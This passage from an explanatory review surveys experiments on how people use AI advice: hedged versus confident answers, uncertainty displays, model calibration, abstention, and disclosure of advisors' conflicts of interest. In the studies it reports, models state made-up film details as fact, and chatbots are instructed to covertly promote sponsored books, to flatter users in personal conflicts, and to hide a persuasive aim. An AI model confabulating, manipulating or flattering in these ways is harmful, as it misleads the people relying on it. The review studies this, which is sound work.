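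The first-person hedge also seems to have affected how people judged answers that did not carry it. People in that group were right on about 74% of the questions with unhedged answers and 76% of those with hedged ones, compared with 64% in the group that never saw a hedge. Seeing the assistant admit doubt on some questions may have made them warier on all of them. The impersonal hedge mainly affected how people judged the answers that carried it. When the AI was wrong, people in the impersonal group were right 48% of the time if the answer was hedged and 33% if it was not, and the 33% matches the group that never saw a hedge. But an impersonal hedge on a right answer lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, while a first-person hedge lowered it by only about three points.

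The study measured how often participants' answers matched the AI's. Its data can't be used to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, because participants gave no answer of their own before they saw the AI's. People who saw the AI's answers agreed with them 81% of the time when the answers had no hedges and 75% of the time when they had the first-person hedge. People who never saw the AI's answers reached the same ones 58% of the time.

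### Doubt about oneself and doubt about the facts

The first-person hedge helped people most, but it also lowered their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, while the impersonal hedge did not lower it. One participant said the assistant was "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust ...". Yet average ratings of the system's ability and honesty barely changed. A company that judges hedges by whether users come back would therefore choose the impersonal hedge or no hedge.

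Earlier research on human advisors found a similar pattern. In the 11 studies reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018), 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They rated advisors who said they were "not sure" lower than confident ones, but did not rate advisors lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability or a statement that one outcome was more likely than another. Advisors can be fully confident in such advice, for example that the chance of rain is 60%. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people who chose between advisors preferred the one whose advice included uncertainty. They disliked only one form of it, a "probably" from an advisor who otherwise seemed confident.

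"It's not clear, but" is closer to uncertain advice because it attributes the doubt to the evidence, while "I'm not sure, but" attributes it to the advisor. Kim and colleagues' participants understood the phrases roughly this way. When asked why the assistant expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to its own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. The first-person pronoun may also weaken a claim by itself. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), a study of human speakers, reports this effect for expressions of certainty.

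Gaertig and Simmons's early studies measured only which advice people liked. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later recorded whether people chose the advisor's forecast over their own, which is closer to measuring a decision. In all but one of their studies, people chose the advisor's forecast somewhat or significantly more often when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. A range can therefore make an advisor more persuasive, but judges can use it to tell which forecasts to trust only if worse forecasts have wider ranges.

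### Displays of uncertainty that discourage checking

An assistant can also show uncertainty without using a hedging phrase. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people similar medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were again right half the time. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw the answer with individual words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A control group saw the answer alone. Everyone could click on links or use a search panel.

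Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, 73% of the time compared with 67% in the control group. The diagram did not change how often people agreed, but it made them check less. They clicked on a link for 32% of the questions instead of 56%, and ran a search for 25% instead of 34%. One person said they had not verified anything because the tool seemed to summarize all the key information. People who saw the diagram or the single score were less confident in their own final answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% with no significant differences.

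Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge an answer's reliability without consulting other sources. If so, it guided them no better than the searches it replaced. A model may give a word a low probability because several other words would have worked equally well, so the word shading can highlight a choice of phrasing and leave a factual error unmarked.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, whose hedges carried less information but helped more. This is possibly because Kim's random placement put a hedge on half of the wrong answers, whereas Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own uncertainty estimates, which they note are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong. A sentence that begins "I'm not sure" also gives people an obvious reason to look elsewhere, whereas a detailed display can look as if the checking has already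 been done.

### Judging an AI partner's puzzle moves

Placement matters more when people have no way to check. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of people solving a puzzle with GPT-4.1. The person saw a target pattern of four pieces. The AI saw 24 pieces, many of them alike, but could not see the target. The person described a piece, and the AI placed one and reported back. If two pieces fitted a description such as "the pink spiral piece", the person could not see which one the AI had chosen.

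The researchers then recruited 210 new participants, who read these conversations up to one of the AI's moves and judged that move as if they were the person working with the AI. They estimated how likely the move was to be right and how confident the AI sounded. They also chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain, or give a more specific instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the material, which differed in the AI's message or in whether the AI's board was visible.

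| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges placed by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

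With the original message, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. The AI often repeated the instruction, so it reported placing the pink piece whether or not it had chosen the right pink piece. A precise description sounded no less confident, but it let people compare the piece with the target, and the share of wrong moves they accepted fell by 21 percentage points.

Hedges placed only on wrong moves lowered acceptance of those moves by another 21 points, a barely significant drop (p = 0.049). With these hedges, people judged the moves about as well as people who could see the board. This version shows hedges at their best, because the researchers used the correct answers to place them, hedging about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. No real assistant could do that reliably. Both hedged versions also included the precise description, so the experiment does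 not show what a hedge would do without it.

For the realistic version, the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. They added a hedge whenever the model spread its probabilities widely over the pieces, with a threshold that flagged about half of its moves. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, placing the hedges at random would have done nearly as well. The model's confidence in its chosen piece did not distinguish right moves from wrong ones at all in this study.

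The next table compares people who saw these hedges with people who saw the same moves with only the description.

| Type of move | Accepted with description only | Accepted with the model's own hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Right but hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong but not hedged | 56% | 62% |
| Right and not hedged | 69% | 72% |

Misplaced hedges lowered acceptance of right moves more than well-placed hedges lowered acceptance of wrong ones. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves that had no hedge, perhaps because they took its absence as a sign that the AI was sure. However, the drop from 87% to 49% is a descriptive result based on only 13 moves, and the drop from 57% to 41% was not significant. How well people judged the moves overall also did not differ significantly between this version and the description alone. The firmer result is that people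 were much worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with the model's own hedges than with perfectly placed ones. There is good evidence that poor placement wastes the benefit of hedging, and weaker evidence that it does harm.

The harm from hedging also depends on how often the AI is right. A good decision here means accepting a right move or declining a wrong one. At the study's accuracy of 36%, people made good decisions about 54% of the time with the model's own hedges and 56% with only the description. If the AI were right 80% of the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, these figures would be 58% and 72%, and even the original message would give 68%. This is only an illustration, because people would probably accept more moves from a better partner. But an accurate assistant gives many more right answers that it could wrongly hedge. Declining a right move would also do little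 harm if the person only asked the AI to confirm it, but the recordings could not show whether this happened.

Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random in the medical study, and GPT-4.1 placed them almost as poorly in the puzzle study, but accuracy improved only in the medical study. There, people who saw a hedge could turn to a search engine. In the puzzle study, they could only ask the AI, which could not reply. Poelitz and colleagues mistakenly cite the medical study as finding that hedges did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people in the hedged groups were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers. But people who saw the first-person hedge were significantly more accurate than those who saw no hedges.

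### What readers infer from a model's explanation

Even a well-placed hedge may not improve the final answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. Across two experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were hard exam questions or trivia, so most people had little besides the wording to judge by. The researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

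To measure confidence sensitivity, the researchers took pairs of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%, but the confidence of people who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%, so the explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' confidence about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the exam questions, people also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

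Long explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length from a bare statement of about nine words to explanations with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Given pairs of one right and one wrong answer, readers of the long explanations were more confident in the right answer in 54% of pairs, compared with 57% for readers of the bare statements.

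The researchers also had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. The wording strongly affected how much people believed the answers. The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate an assistant that hedges accurately. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

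For the exam questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. With the matched hedges, they had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but their choices were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, saying it is unsure can help a person decide correctly only if they already have the right answer or can find it. A doctor who has examined the patient may have it, and someone who can run a search may find it. A person with no knowledge of the subject and no other source gains little from learning that the assistant is unsure, except perhaps a reason to put off the decision, which these experiments did not allow.

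### How well models place their hedges

Models often don't say they are unsure even when their own estimates suggest they should. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 separately about its puzzle moves, it gave its chosen pieces an average 55% probability of being right, and 53% of them were. But GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%, and all three used general hedges less than 1% of the time. GPT-5 did target its questions fairly well. It asked for clarification on 22% of the instructions that had led to a wrong move in the original recordings, and on 11% of those that had led to a right one.

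The models' uncertainty estimates did not reflect some kinds of error. Vaguer instructions made the models more uncertain, as they should. Adding similar pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the models' uncertainty. The models tended to settle on one of the similar pieces almost as firmly as on the right one, so even an honest report of their confidence will not alert anyone to this kind of error.

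A hedge also needs a consistent meaning. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people, but a reader could still learn what it meant if the model always used it the same way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" consistently. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a statement, they asked it the same question several times and counted how often its other responses contradicted the statement. They then averaged this confidence over all the statements containing a given phrase.

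Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, the phrases clustered in a narrow range of confidence, and their meaning shifted between kinds of tasks. For GPT-5, the confidence associated with a phrase differed from the model's actual confidence by an average of 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new questions of the same kind, and by 0.26 on other kinds. Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order, but for many of them this was largely because the ranking included statements with no hedge. Readers can therefore learn more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

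People may also interpret expressions of uncertainty differently from the way models use them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the numerical meanings people give to 115 such expressions with how models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, use them. The models often attached much less uncertainty to words such as "possible" than people do, so a reader might dismiss an answer that the model had good reason to give. Even so, the human interpretations predicted which answers were right better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set tested.

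Part of the difficulty is turning numbers into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models by giving them sets of probabilities from an imaginary forecasting system and asking them to choose the best description from a fixed list. The models usually made the same choice for the same numbers, but their choices did not follow the size of the numbers well. They were worse at describing how certain a forecast was than how likely the event was. Giving them the relevant summary figures did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4.

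Training can make a model's words fit its internal confidence much better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had small open models state a confidence score for each sentence they wrote. They rewarded a model when the score matched how consistently it made the same claim across repeated answers, and gave extra weight to good responses when the model had also predicted how good this match was. Another model then turned the scores into suitable hedges. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between stated and internal confidence, one model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and another of the same size rose from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with instructions designed to help them. The training did not make the small models less accurate.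 Models released since these studies may place hedges better.

Matching a model's words to its internal confidence is not enough, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as sure of it. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how closely internal confidence matched whether the answers were correct. The average squared error of that confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.26 in one of the small models and from 0.31 to 0.19 in the other. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had errors of 0.19 and 0.15, partly because they were right more often. In these larger models, internal confidence seems to be less of a problem than the confidence they express to the user.

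Human raters overwhelmingly preferred the trained models' hedges to those from an earlier training method, and found them more natural and more helpful. But the raters judged only the wording and made no decisions with it, so whether these hedges help people reach better answers is still untested. More faithful wording alone would not have been enough to help people in the puzzle study, because GPT-4.1 was about as confident in its wrong moves as in its right ones.

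## Assistants that answer when they do not know: questions about film details

People who don't know the answer to a question may stop saying so if an assistant answers every question, including those it doesn't know the answer to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

### Six questions about films

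Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the animal on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. They typed their answers and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. A tentative guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

Some participants had no AI, and the others had a language model called Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers asked about film details that online text rarely mentions, so that the model would make something up. In the first experiment people queried the model live, and in the other four they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from it. For the question about the pirate ship, the recorded answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, each stated as fact. The researchers accepted a sea monster, a griffin, a dragon or a bird as correct.

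When people had access to the model, their "I don't know" answers fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The third experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI, their confidence averaged 30 and they got 28% of the questions right, so they were well calibrated. With AI, their confidence averaged 76 and they got 10% right.

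Press coverage has combined figures from different experiments. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The "I don't know" figures come from the second experiment, which had the largest drop of the five, while the accuracy figures are averages over the last three experiments. In the third experiment, the only one to measure confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that rating their confidence encouraged people to guess, which would explain why so few said "I don't know" even without AI.

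### Advice on request and advice on display

In the fourth experiment, as in the first three, people saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it. In the fifth, it appeared automatically beside every question. In both experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". They saw a reminder of these rules on every question.

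| Experiment | Access to AI | Paid for accuracy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | None | No | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Fourth | On request | No | 11% | 88% | 2% |
| Fourth | None | Yes | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Fourth | On request | Yes | 16% | 76% | 8% |
| Fifth | None | No | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Fifth | Displayed | No | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| Fifth | None | Yes | 27% | 34% | 39% |
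| Fifth | Displayed | Yes | 14% | 79% | 7% |

Having to ask for advice made little difference, probably because most people asked anyway. When they weren't paid for accuracy, they asked on 5.3 of the six questions on average. Accuracy was slightly lower when the advice appeared automatically, but this compares two experiments with different participants.

In the fourth experiment, without payment, the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. About 30 points came from a fall in "I don't know" answers and 17 from a fall in right ones, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have worked out. They had not committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them easier to sway.

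### What happens when the AI is sometimes right

Because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions the AI would get wrong, their results measure the harm of wrong answers, not the average effect of AI advice. Only two of the AI's 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a white football uniform, match answers the researchers accepted. Someone who copied the AI every time could have scored about 11%, close to what people with AI scored.

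A better model would probably have raised accuracy. In July 2026 the researchers put the same questions to three newer models, and the paper prints their replies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six questions right, according to the paper's list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied either model's answers would have scored about three times as high as people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't delegating sensibly when they relied on the AI, because its advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone who has generally had good answers from AI systems has some reason to trust the next answer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

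In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy at random, which gives a better idea of the average effect. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model. On each puzzle, it gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

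People consulted the assistant on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. In a second experiment, they followed 75% of its wrong answers with unlimited time and 72% with 30 seconds per puzzle. People accepted a similar share of wrong moves, 78%, in the puzzle study with GPT-4.1's original messages.

The 80% figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because the assistant gave the wrong answers that people tend to give anyway. People without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Participants also recorded no first answer, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate.

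People solved 46% of the puzzles correctly without AI. With the assistant, they solved 71% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those two figures average 51%, so even an assistant that was wrong half the time slightly improved people's accuracy overall. If people had responded to its answers the same way however often it was right, it would have needed to be right only about 36% of the time to do no net harm. In practice, people might learn to distrust an assistant that made so many mistakes.

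### Paying people to be right

Payment made people somewhat more careful with the AI in the film study. In the fourth experiment, they asked for its answer on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3. Their "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Among people without AI, payment raised "I don't know" answers from 32% to 41% but didn't improve accuracy. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but the two increases did not differ significantly.

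Payment helped only a little, though. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents without AI. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have lost nothing.

This finding also conflicts with Harvey and Fischer's result with human advisors, where people took more advice on the judgments that mattered most. The two tasks differ in many ways, but one possible reason for the conflicting results is that an "I don't know" option gives people another way to avoid responsibility for a mistake.

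Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people need less confidence to answer a question once they have seen a fluent answer. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that people need as much confidence as before but the AI makes them more confident. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, people who had both AI and payment reported an average confidence of 74, so by their own estimate answering was usually worthwhile. If misplaced confidence is the main problem, raising the stakes will help less than showing people when the AI is unreliable.

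Payment combined with feedback seems to work better. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, but still accepted more than half of them. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, though the feedback probably mattered because it let people discover that the assistant made mistakes.

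### Confidence in the answer and confidence in oneself

People who report more confidence after using AI may trust the AI's answer, or they may think they know more themselves. Marcoccia and colleagues point to earlier research in which people who had searched the internet overrated their own knowledge. But they asked their own participants "How confident are you about your answer?", and someone who had copied the AI's answer would have been rating the AI. Shaw and Nave also measured confidence in the answers, which averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly as the assistant gave more wrong answers.

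Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured people's confidence in themselves separately from their confidence in the AI's information. In their second experiment, 300 people planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated both kinds of confidence before and after planning each one. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to receive plans written by GPT-4 for the second and third events.

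Receiving advice raised confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised self-confidence, but the evidence for this is weaker. On average, self-confidence after the task was no higher with advice than without it. Their conclusion rests on a barely significant interaction (p = 0.042), in which self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence afterwards less strongly among people who received advice. This fits a small gain for those who started out unsure and a small loss for those who started out sure. The advice also had no effect on how confident people felt before planning the fourth event, which they did without AI. The jump from 30 to 76 in the film study therefore probably mostly reflects trust in the AI's answers.

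The event-planning experiment also shows that advice can displace people's own ideas. The researchers had removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who received the AI plan included 18% of these steps in their own plans, while those without it included 25%. The advised plans were still more complete overall, containing 55.5% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 43.5% for the unadvised plans. As with the film questions, people who saw an answer lost some of what they would have come up with alone, but here the advice was good enough to make up for it.

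### When the assistant declines to answer

The film study compares an AI that gives wrong answers with no AI, but not with an AI that admits it doesn't know. The group without AI is a rough substitute, because an assistant that declines to answer leaves people with what they already know. On that assumption, declining would have raised accuracy on the film questions from about 11% to 28%. However, people also learn from an admission of ignorance that a question is hard. This might make more of them say "I don't know", or send them to look elsewhere, as "I'm not sure" seems to have done in the medical study. Testing this would require giving some people a wrong answer and others an admission of ignorance on the same question, which no study seems to have done yet.

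Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, varied whether an assistant declines, but all the advice in their experiment was correct. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, participants gave a first answer, saw a message from the AI, and then gave a final answer. One group always received advice. The other group was told that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers had picked at random. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

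| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% (difference not significant) |

Among people who rated themselves as skilled, the selective advisor, which sometimes declined to answer, seems to have prevented a loss of interest in its advice. When their first answer was poor, those with the constant advisor took its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With the selective advisor, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. This analysis was exploratory and used few cases.

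Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes declined to answer. But by their own estimate, mental effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. The AI that always answered may also have annoyed confident people. On two decisions, it never confirmed their choice, so if they had already picked one of the two good options, it recommended the other. The researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with these people and how often they later took its advice, but with only 115 self-rated experts in the two groups combined, they could have missed one.

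An assistant that declines too often may also lose its users. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an AI assistant for policy and development research. The assistant tells users when it can't answer. Some valued its honesty, but one warned that if it kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google". Users who switch wouldn't necessarily be worse off, since people who relied on their own searches did best in the medical study.

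## Advisors that disclose a bias or change their advice: coin jars and policy advice

An assistant that declines to answer is open about what it doesn't know. Advisors can also disclose what they stand to gain from their advice, or that they have changed their minds. When an advisor discloses an interest, the judge can tell in which direction the advice may be wrong, which she can't tell from a hedge, but she still has to work out by how much.

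An advisor has a conflict of interest when it gains from a decision that is bad for the judge, such as when a financial advisor earns a commission on a poor fund. Regulators often require advisors to disclose the conflict so that people can be more skeptical of the advice.

### Paying advisors for high estimates

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the judge. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, gives the full results. In the experiment, 147 students acted as judges or advisors and estimated the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Judges read an advisor's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then wrote an estimate. They earned more for closer estimates.

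In one condition, advisors also earned more when the judge was accurate, and the judges knew this. In the other two conditions, advisors earned more when the judge's estimate was too high. One of these groups of judges did not know this, while the other saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion about the advisor's pay.

| Average per jar | Advisor paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
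|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Judge's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of judge's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the judges' errors 30% larger. Advisors raised their suggestions by $4.00 when the judge knew about their pay, but the gap between the advice and the judge's estimate grew by only about $2.50, a statistically insignificant increase. The judges did not discount the advice enough to make up for the extra exaggeration.

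Judges who saw the disclosure gave the least accurate individual estimates. Their estimates varied more, but the errors largely canceled out, so the average was almost exactly right. People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. This explains why the undisclosed conflict did no measurable harm. It also makes the experiment an awkward test of disclosure, because a judge who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer.

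A second experiment in the dissertation avoids this problem. It had 261 people estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each judge kept the same advisor throughout. Advisors who were paid for high estimates suggested $236,138 on average when their interest was undisclosed and $255,394 when they had to disclose it. Judges discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, and here discounting moved their estimates toward the true prices. They still earned over a third less per house than judges who had not been told of the advisor's interest.

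### Why disclosure backfired

Cain and colleagues propose two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosure. One is strategic, in that advisors who expect the judge to discount their advice inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing, in which advisors feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that examined both mechanisms.

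Judges don't know how large the bias is, and people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to get them to answer too high or too low, and others read that it was random. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

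The coin and house experiments measure the combined effect of how advisors and judges responded to disclosure. The house data allow a rough guess at the outcome if the advisors had not reacted. Judges who knew about the conflict gave estimates about $25,600 below the advice. If they had taken the same amount off the less inflated advice given without disclosure, their average estimate would have been about $210,500, compared with $221,209 without disclosure and a true average of $190,384. They would probably have taken off somewhat less, since milder advice is less suspicious, but disclosure would still have helped them.

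### Feeling obliged to follow distrusted advice

Disclosure can also lead judges to follow advice they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) had pairs of strangers meet in person. The judge had to choose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes. In a pretest for the first experiment, 98% of people preferred the better lottery. The judges saw all the prizes, so they didn't need the advisor's knowledge. Most advisors would get a prize only if the judge chose the worse lottery, and some had to disclose this to the judge in writing.

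| Share of judges who chose the worse lottery | Not disclosed | Disclosed by a third party | Disclosed by the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 42% | – | 76% |
| Experiment 2, larger prizes | 30% | – | 75% |
| Experiment 3 | – | 53% | 75% |
| Experiment 4, advisor knows the judge was told | – | 60% | 77% |
| Experiment 4, advisor doesn't know | – | 43% | – |
| Experiment 5, choice in front of the advisor | 21% | – | 71% |
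| Experiment 5, choice in private | 12% | – | 42% |

In the first two experiments, judges who received a bad recommendation trusted it less after the advisor disclosed a bias, but felt more uncomfortable turning it down and more pressure to help the advisor. The researchers compare the disclosure to a panhandler's request, because once both people know that the advisor will lose out if the advice is rejected, turning it down feels like refusing to do a favor. In the fifth experiment, judges who had chosen in front of the advisor could reconsider after the advisor left. Among those who had received a disclosure, the share choosing the worse lottery fell from 71% to 41%.

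In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), the same three researchers, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, later found that people also fear that rejecting advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation of dishonesty. Disclosure can even increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) reports that blog readers took a disclosed interest as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

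Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge these results and accept that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Real advisors with a conflict of interest often believe their own advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but with advisors who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

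### What carries over to an AI advisor

Disclosure is probably less likely to make a chatbot exaggerate than a human advisor, though this is an inference from the human experiments. If the chatbot's instructions stay the same, adding a label to the screen shouldn't make it exaggerate more. But a shop that loses sales after labeling its sponsored products could tell its chatbot to push them harder, and a model trained to maximize sales while users see the label could learn to do so without being told.

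The pressure to be helpful should also be weaker with a chatbot, because people usually decide in private after talking to it, the disclosure often comes from the website, and rejecting the advice doesn't deprive a stranger of a prize. But privacy did not remove the effect in the lottery experiments, and some people may feel awkward about rejecting a chatbot's advice.

The judge's difficulty in discounting the advice remains. Three experiments from 2026 test this part of the problem, with mixed results.

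In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Of the people who used an ordinary search page that ranked these books near the top, 22% chose one. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labeled those books "Sponsored", 56% chose one. This drop from 61% was not statistically significant, although the standard errors are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 points.

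These readers may have been reasonable to ignore the labels. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were no worse on average than the others. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people in all the groups kept their book about equally often. After the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, both in the group that had seen the labels and in the groups that had been persuaded without them. Apparently, people had not learned everything they wanted to know from the labels.

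A general warning did little in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less and found it slightly less objective, but the banner had no statistically significant effect on how convinced they were that they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. A small effect on how right they felt is still possible, since the confidence interval extends to about a fifth of a standard deviation.

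A more specific disclosure worked much better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. The chatbot behaved the same way in every group and could not react to the disclosure, so the experiment isolates the judge's response.

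| What people were told | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| That, and the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

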